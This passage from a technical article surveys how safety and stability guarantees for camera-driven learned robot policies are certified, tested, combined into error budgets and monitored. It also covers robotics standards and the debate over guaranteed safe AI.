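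A bound on the shift also helps. If no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, a 95 percent guarantee becomes at least 92 percent, so an engineer can calibrate for 98 percent to keep 95. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates the worst-case shift to carry probabilistic stability and safety guarantees across a policy update in this way. It also notes that adaptive methods, which adjust the bound as errors come in, generally give no such guarantee for control. Another approach gives more weight to old data that resemble what the new policy will encounter. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), these weights are hard to evaluate in high dimensions, which has held back practical use. The difficulty is especially severe for camera images because they have so many dimensions.

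### Certifying a region from its worst samples

Uniform sampling wastes most of its samples on states that are obviously fine. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) instead searches for the worst states and estimates how much worse the true worst case could be. The method needs the plant's equations, a proposed Lyapunov function V and a small inner set already proved safe. It then has to show that dV/dt is negative everywhere between the inner set and the edge of the claimed region.

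The program runs many searches from random states, each climbing towards higher values of dV/dt with some added noise. It divides the final values into blocks and keeps the largest from each. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed, and under the method's assumptions the distribution has a finite upper end equal to the true maximum of dV/dt. The program fits the distribution, estimates its upper end, and refits it to resampled data to get an upper confidence limit. If this limit is negative and the fit passes a statistical check, the program accepts the region and tries a larger one.

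A search that climbs dV/dt can find violations much more often than uniform sampling. In the running example with |u| ≤ 1 and V = x², a claimed region from |x| = 0.1 to 0.501 extends slightly too far. A uniform sample lands in the strip where the claim fails about once in 400 draws. But dV/dt increases with |x| beyond |x| = 1/3, so about 40 percent of searches would start on a slope that leads to that strip.

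The method certified 83 percent of the true region of attraction of the two-dimensional Van der Pol oscillator at 99 percent confidence. Sum-of-squares programming, which proves such inequalities exactly for polynomials, certified 95 percent with the same V. Zanotta and colleagues certified 37 percent with a simpler V of their own. They also completed the procedure for a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99 percent, while no exact method in the comparison could handle more than 20 variables within the ten-minute limit.

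The 500-variable result is weaker than it sounds, because the system is linear and its stability can be determined directly from the eigenvalues of its matrix. The estimate also becomes sensitive to small fitting errors in high dimensions. For an ordinary rounded peak in N dimensions, the theorem implies that the fitted distribution has a shape parameter of -2/N, which puts the estimated maximum N/2 scale units above the distribution's location. With 500 variables, the shape parameter is -0.004 and the distance is 250 units. A fit that returned -0.008 instead would halve that distance.

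"Certification" here means that the confidence level holds if the assumptions do. The searches must have run long enough to reach their long-run distribution, the blocks must be large, and the highest peak must be isolated, without a plateau. If no search starts near a narrow peak, the remaining data can fit perfectly even though the region contains a violation. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run can't generally confirm adequate coverage, and they call the result a conditional statistical certificate.

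### Large robot policies under careful testing

SCORE needs equations, so the evidence for a complete robot with a camera still comes from trials. One of the most careful studies is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute. They pretrained diffusion policies on almost 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them for single tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch. They ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and over 47,000 in simulation. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition on the real robots, and usually 200 in simulation.

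The people running the real trials didn't know which policy was in control, and they matched each starting scene to a reference image on a screen. A separate group rechecked about 27 percent of the recorded trials and disagreed about success in 2.3 percent of those. An error rate of that size matters little when policies succeed half the time, but it would undermine a claim that a robot fails in less than 1 percent of trials.

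Barreiros and colleagues show on their project website that even 50 trials usually leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide for a policy's success rate. They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. They made their own tasks deliberately hard, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the absolute success rates.

Success rates fell on most of the familiar tasks when the testers changed conditions such as lighting, textures, camera positions or objects. The fine-tuned policies significantly outperformed policies trained from scratch on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal simulated conditions, and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. But on one cup-turning task under normal conditions, the fine-tuned robot stayed in its initial pose in 89 of 200 trials. It didn't do this under the changed conditions, so testing only under the nominally harder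 conditions would have missed the fault.

### Borrowing trials from a simulator

A simulator can supply thousands of trials overnight, but the zero-failure bound then applies only to the simulated robot, which can perform very differently from the real one. In results from the AutoEval project that Abuelsamen cites, one policy completed a task in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 on the real arm. Barreiros and colleagues also found two tasks that went better in reality than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the likely cause was a time limit that stopped simulated trials too soon. The simulators underestimated real performance in these cases, but overestimating it would be more dangerous.

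*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses real trials to correct a success rate estimated in simulation. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 percent of 2,000 simulated trials. Testers then try it in 60 further situations, both in simulation and on the robot, and it succeeds in 75 percent of the simulated trials and 65 percent of the real ones. Simulation overestimates success by 10 points in these situations, so the corrected estimate is 80 - 10 = 70 percent. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the correction, so it remains valid however bad the simulator is, provided that the situations are independent draws from the stated distribution.

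One test combined real and simulated trials of a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using a score that gave partial credit. For a diffusion policy, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. Adding 700 simulations to 60 real evaluations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25 percent. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent. Without the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about -0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulator had apparently predicted which position was hard, but little about the differences among the easier ones. Even an unlimited number of simulations can't remove the uncertainty in the 60 paired comparisons.

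### What makes a result lapse

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. Barreiros and colleagues state that their intervals don't include the variation between training runs, so retraining the same design on the same data could give a different success rate. After testing, they also found that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the pretraining data. Repeating the real trials was too expensive, so they checked a corrected model in a smaller simulated experiment. It did slightly better or worse than the original under normal conditions and better under changed ones, but the real-world results still come from the faulty version. At two minutes per trial, including the reset, repeating 299 trials takes about ten hours and repeating 2,995 takes about 100.

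New hardware has the same effect, and so do slow changes. During the Toyota project, the team replaced the grippers, fingers and wrist cameras, and ran all the reported real trials on the new version. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the reasons a calibrated threshold may need refitting.

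A controller that passes every trial can still fail often with new objects. Suppose testers draw starts uniformly from |x| ≤ 0.45, and the limited loop passes all 299 trials because every such start converges. If a heavier load then raises the drift to 2.5x, the loop converges only from |x| < 0.4, and about 11 percent of starts from the same distribution fail. The load also invalidates the stability proof, but the assumed drift is explicit in the proof, so an engineer can measure the new drift and see the problem. Engineers can make a similar check against a test report only if the testers recorded which loads they used.

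## Combining partial guarantees for a bounded operating region

A heavier load affects the stability proof, shrinks the safe set, and may cause the arm to swing into postures where nobody has measured the camera's error. An engineer can make claims about the whole robot only if the assumptions behind each component's guarantee follow from what the other components provide.

### Contracts between components

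Engineers can write these dependencies as contracts, each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, a run satisfies a contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee holds. For example, if a camera's contract assumes daylight, any output at night satisfies it.

To join two contracts, the engineer has to prove that the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the next. Suppose the controller in the running example assumes a camera error of at most 0.1 at every moment. A camera that guarantees an error of at most 0.08 at every moment satisfies this assumption, but one with an average error of 0.01 may not, because it could be exact for 49 seconds and off by 0.5 for the next second. With the motor limited to |u| ≤ 1, half a second of that error is enough to move the state from the target to beyond 0.5.

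For a VLA, the guarantees often can't be combined at this step, because a stability proof usually needs an error limit that holds at every moment, and the imitation theorems bound only an average error over starting situations.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the plant's dynamics from the camera and its network. Standard tools can analyse the controller and dynamics and derive the requirements that the camera and network must meet. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automatic aircraft landing, points out that requirements derived this way ignore the perception component itself. They may call for an accuracy that no network achieves.

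*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) sets out two conditions for a usable perception contract. The contract must cover everything the network outputs in the stated part of the environment, and the loop must keep its invariant set when the contract replaces the network. In the running example, an error bound of 0.2 might be true of a camera but too loose for the loop to keep its invariant set. A bound of 0.01 would be tight enough, but the camera might not meet it.

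Two components can have matching numbers and still be incompatible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a contract also state the units, the coordinate system, how long a reading is valid, and what the component outputs when it doesn't know. For example, mismatched coordinate frames and timing were among the suspected causes when OpenVLA failed on the UR5e arm.

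### Two stable parts, one unstable loop

Contracts can also form a circle, in which each component's error feeds the other's. Take two components, each with a state of one number:

dx/dt = -x + 2y and dy/dt = -y + 2x.

Each component is stable by itself, because x decays to zero when y is held at zero, and y does the same when x is held at zero. But if they are connected and both start at 0.1, both grow as e^t and reach 0.74 after two seconds.

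A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a lasting input. If y never exceeds 1 in size, x eventually stays within 2, so the gain from y to x is 2. The gain from x to y is also 2, so a deviation can come back four times as large after one trip round the loop. The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains to be below 1. Reducing both gains to 0.5 satisfies it. Reducing only one to 0.3 also satisfies it, because the product is then 0.6, so one component can magnify errors if the other shrinks them enough.

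The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the second equation is dy/dt = -y - 2x, the product of the gains is still 4, but the state spirals into zero. Gains measure only the size of an effect, so they don't reflect that the feedback between the two components is now negative.

The running example contains such a circle if the camera becomes less accurate as distance from the target increases. Suppose its error is at most 0.05 plus a fraction p of the distance. The gain from camera error to final deviation is 3, so the small-gain condition is 3p < 1. Without other errors or a motor limit, the final deviation is at most 0.15/(1 - 3p). This bound is 0.15 for p = 0, 0.21 for p = 0.1 and 0.38 for p = 0.2.

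A safety filter and a VLA may also affect each other in a loop. When AEGIS lifted the arm to unfamiliar heights, the VLA behaved erratically and could need further correction. Applying the small-gain condition would require knowing how fast the VLA's errors grow as the arm moves away from familiar postures. The experiments report collision and success rates, which don't measure that growth.

### The full error budget

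The budget for the running example combines three limits. The camera reports x + w, where the error w is at most e in size. The action differs by v from what u = -3x would command for that report, and v is at most d in size. The motor then clips the command to |u| ≤ 1:

dx/dt = 2x + clip(-3(x + w) + v).

For positive x, the worst errors are those that weaken the push, w = -e and v = d. Whatever the errors do within their limits, dx/dt is therefore no larger than the greater of two numbers:

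2x - 1 and -x + 3e + d.

The first applies when the motor is at its limit and is negative when x is below 0.5. The second applies otherwise and is negative when x is above 3e + d. If 3e + d is below 0.5, both are negative between these two values, so x must fall there. By symmetry, x must rise between −0.5 and −(3e + d). The state therefore settles within 3e + d of the target from any start with |x| below 0.5.

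With e = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the state settles within 0.4. If d rises to 0.2, the sum is 0.5 and the settling guarantee no longer holds, even though each component may look only a little worse. The worst errors then push the state towards 0.5 wherever it starts, and any extra error would carry it past the point where the motor can bring it back.

The final bound multiplies camera error e by three and action error d by one, so reducing e by 0.03 lowers the bound as much as reducing d by 0.09. Raising the controller's gain from 3 to 10 changes the bound to (10e + d)/8, which is only 0.15 for e = 0.1 and d = 0.2. But the higher gain also reduces the delay the loop can tolerate.

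Delay also uses up part of the margin. While |x| is below 0.5, the state moves at no more than 2 per second, so a reading that is τ seconds old adds at most 2τ to the camera's error and 6τ to the final deviation. With e = d = 0.1, the remaining margin of 0.1 allows a delay of just under 17 milliseconds, but π0.7 needs at least 38 milliseconds to compute a chunk. With e = d = 0.05, the allowable delay rises to almost 50 milliseconds. This calculation is crude, and a more careful one would probably allow longer delays.

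An outside push of up to D weakens the guarantee more than an equal error in the command, because it still acts when the motor is at its limit. The bound on the final deviation becomes 3e + d + D, and the starting range shrinks to (1 - D)/2. With e = d = 0.1 and D = 0.05, the state settles within 0.45 from any start below 0.475. With D = 0.07, the settling bound of 0.47 exceeds the starting range of 0.465, so the proof fails.

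The engineer can enforce d, the maximum difference between the network's action and the simple controller's command, instead of measuring it. A line of code can limit this difference to 0.1, so d = 0.1 holds for any network. This requires a simple controller that could roughly do the task alone. Such a controller exists for holding a position but not for folding a shirt, so for most VLA tasks the engineer still has to measure d.

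The table lists what each part of a robot can contribute to such a budget. The first column gives the section that explains each result.

| Part | Provable | Assumed | Only measurable | What voids the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (Cameras, language and the pretrained backbone) | A final deviation in proportion to the error limit e | The limit holds wherever the loop can go | The value of e under stated conditions | New lighting, a similar-looking object, a moved camera |
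| Action generation (The action generator) | Clipped actions stay within their limits; on some stable plants, errors don't compound | Stable plant, smooth policy, suitable recordings | Imitation error, success rate | Fine-tuning, new tasks, objects the arm can displace |
| Timing (Inference delay and the time between decisions) | Stability for all delays below a computed limit | A longest delay, or a timer that enforces one | Usual inference times on the installed hardware | A stall with no timer, or a fallback that takes over too late |
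| Low-level control (The low-level controller and the robot's mechanics) | Convergence to a fixed target; a tube around a slow reference | Equations of motion, heaviest load, enough motor force | Friction, load, wear | Overload, slipping, unmodelled contact |
| Safety filter (Safety filters and fallback controllers) | The state stays in the safe set, whatever the network proposes | Correct dynamics, state estimate and unsafe set | How often perception misses a hazard | A missed hazard, or no permitted action |

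When a limit holds only with some probability, so does the combined claim. If e holds throughout a run with probability at least 98 percent and d with probability at least 97 percent, both hold with probability at least 95 percent. This is because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failure, even if the failures have a common cause. The confidence levels of the two measurements combine in the same way, so two limits that each have 95 percent confidence hold jointly with at least 90 percent confidence.

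### Writing down the operating region

The combined claim applies only inside an operating region, which has to be specific enough for someone to check whether the robot is in it. For an arm that packs machine parts, the region might read as follows:

- Tasks: two fixed commands, "pack" and "unpack".
- Objects: 12 listed parts, none heavier than 1 kilogram.
- Surroundings: light between 300 and 800 lux, a dry table, nobody within reach.
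- Timing: every action chunk arrives within 150 milliseconds.
- Versions: the tested network weights, gripper and camera mount.

Each line in the definition of the operating region should match an assumption in one of the contracts. Every assumption also needs a line, because otherwise nobody will check it once the robot is running. For example, if the camera's error was measured only between 300 and 800 lux, the definition should include those limits.

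Simple instruments can check some of these lines. A clock measures the delay, a light meter the lighting, and joint torque sensors the weight of a part. Another kind of monitor compares the robot's motion with the model's prediction. If a load raises the drift in the running example from 2x to 2.5x, the velocity at x = 0.3 differs from the prediction by 0.15 per second. This difference is small compared with the error in the camera readings, which may each be off by 0.1, so the monitor may detect it only after some delay.

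Monitoring also uses some of the margin, because the monitor must switch to a fallback while the fallback can still recover the state. Suppose the monitor reads the camera every 0.05 seconds and the fallback can recover from any state below 0.5. If the network pushes outward at full strength, the state can go from 0.40 to 0.495 between two readings, so the monitor must switch by the time the true state reaches 0.40. With e = d = 0.1, the reading may be 0.1 too low, so the monitor must switch at a reading of 0.3. But the loop may settle at 0.35 in normal operation, where even an exact reading would trigger the switch. With e = d = 0.05, the loop settles within 0.2 and readings stay within 0.25, while the monitor can wait until a reading of 0.35 to switch.

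The fallback also needs its own sensor. If the monitor switches to the fallback because the camera has failed, a fallback that depends on the same camera can't be trusted.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

No simple instrument can tell whether a scene resembles the ones in the tests, so engineers use learned detectors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes several. One scores how likely a sequence of images is under a network that predicts video. Another raises an alarm when a learned model of the robot's surroundings gives uncertain predictions, and it needs no recorded failures for training. But like the policy, the networks behind these detectors are trained on limited data, and they can give wrong outputs with high confidence.

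Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of familiar ones. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then among 100,000 scenes it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 999 false alarms. In the five it misses, the robot carries on with no guarantee. More than nine alarms in ten are false, so operators will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, and it will then miss more unfamiliar scenes. The 95 percent is also optimistic, because testers can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar scene they thought to collect.

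A second detector helps if the two rarely miss the same scenes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that two redundant components that each fail at most once in n cases will fail together at most once in n² cases, if their failures are independent. For n = 100, this would reduce the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Detectors trained on the same pictures may not fail independently.

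More capable checkers can be too slow. *LEASH* (2026) puts three safety gates around a robot's planner, each using a model to score an instruction or action in its visual context. A general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, took about 20 seconds per call, and a task needed ten or more calls, so the checks alone took over three minutes. LEASH instead uses decision models, which quickly return a score or a choice rather than writing text. That makes the gates practical, but the scores still come from a learned model, so somebody has to measure their error rate.

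### What standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard for robots that fall over without active control. It lists the standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), as a committee draft under consultation and gives no publication date. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, gave a target of about May 2028. Mint also gives mid-2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, and the German standards body DIN lists a planned European version.

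The draft's own operating region is workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A separate Part 2 will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular applications. The published scope mentions neither neural networks nor stability proofs. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that a new working group on humanoid datasets will take up data criteria for AI-based humanoids, so requirements for the learned parts may come from that group.

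For conventional industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers risk assessment, safety functions, and their verification and validation. A safety function is a control function that people's safety depends on, such as stopping the arm when a gate opens. A common target, called performance level d, is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing through testing alone that a neural network meets this target would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on one robot, and the testing would have to start again after any fine-tuning.

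Functional-safety engineers therefore usually leave the learned policy out of the safety function and let a simpler system override it, as in the Simplex architecture. According to Mint, Agility's humanoids at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. The cage protects people outside it without relying on the network, but it also prevents the robots from working beside them.

Manufacturers who want to remove the cage are adding other layers of protection. Nvidia has announced a safety system that interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. If a learned model interprets the data, the safety case has to include its error rate. Neura Robotics says its two-legged robot tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate puts its robot on a wheeled base with the battery at the bottom,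 so it stays upright without power and can still use switching off as a fallback.

### How far could such proofs extend?

The running example has an equation for the plant, a region the state must stay in, and an argument connecting the two. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same structure for AI systems in general and call it guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The world model must include every future effect that matters to the specification. The AI system itself doesn't have to be understandable, so the proposal could in principle cover a VLA.

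"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, so a learned simulator of a kitchen would be at that level. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law are at level 4.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that this plan can't deliver strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for a human body or a city street. His main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars, whose engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults but proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk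 of failure in Mars missions, so eliminating every software fault would still leave about four fifths of the risk. He adds that self-driving cars, despite heavy investment, come with no proof that they won't crash.

He also doubts that anyone could measure the world well enough to start the calculation. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell, with 2 billion atoms, covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. This objection matters more for predicting the effects of a virus than for controlling an arm, because sensors can measure the arm's joint angles, but it also applies to the arm when the state includes details that are harder to measure, such as the folds of a shirt.

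Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A proof needs a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything the real system might do and possibly more. The limits e, d and D in the error budget work this way because they allow any error up to a stated size. Ammann also gives the example of a table-tennis robot whose developers modelled the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs. The approximation had no certified error bound, but she suggests that a monitor could compare it with real data and switch to a backup controller.

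Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticised the approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, answered her that it is "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. He supports monitoring but says it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. His first objection is serious, because a model can always be made sound by widening its limits, but eventually nothing follows from it. In the running example, widening d from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough to lose the result. Nobody has shown that anything could still be proved with limits wide enough to cover crumpled shirts and curious children. His objection about monitoring seems weaker, because the guarantees are conditional and a monitor checks the conditions.

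Dalrymple and colleagues include doubts about the model in the guarantee itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. This is demanding for a robot, which takes many steps in a short time. At 50 steps a second, an ε of one in 1,000 gives a guarantee of only 37 percent over 20 seconds. A 99 percent guarantee over an hour would require ε to be below about 6 in 100 million.

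Short horizons are less of a problem than Dickson suggests. Ammann notes that one version of Simplex needs to check the advanced controller only a couple of steps ahead, to confirm that the backup controller could still recover. A walking humanoid, however, has no backup controller with a proof.

Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, argues in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. For the same reason, the undecidability theorems don't rule out verifying small neural controllers. A commenter replied that it is much easier to prove things about a system's own behaviour than to prove that it won't harm anything else. For example, a program can be proved never to run two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it won't trigger an unknown bug in a distant server would require a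 description of that server. For a robot, the first kind of proof could show that the arm stays inside a box, while the second would have to show that the robot never causes an accident in a home.

Dickson's last objection is that a machine's owner can't easily tell whether it matches the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. These can confirm that a robot is running the tested network weights, but they can't detect a worn gear or a knocked camera, so a robot's certificate would also depend on the regular physical inspections that Dickson says such proofs need.

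The main attempt to put the idea into practice has since changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical applications. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency would no longer fund a specialised machine-learning team, because general models were acquiring the needed skills by themselves. ARIA also widened the scope of the programme's tools from the control of physical systems to software and hardware verification. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* explains that by May 2026, when Ammann was in charge, the programme had moved £18 million into those tools and judged timely international agreement on the original safeguards less likely.

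Its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's stated reasons are urgency and faster feedback rather than agreement with Dickson, and physical systems such as power grids remain on its list. But the choice fits his expectation that verification will help software most in the near term. He also expects it to help make cars and drones safer by proving properties of their approximate world models while they run. Ammann considers the approach best suited to domains that science understands well, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. By her criteria, a caged arm handling listed parts is a far better candidate than a household robot.
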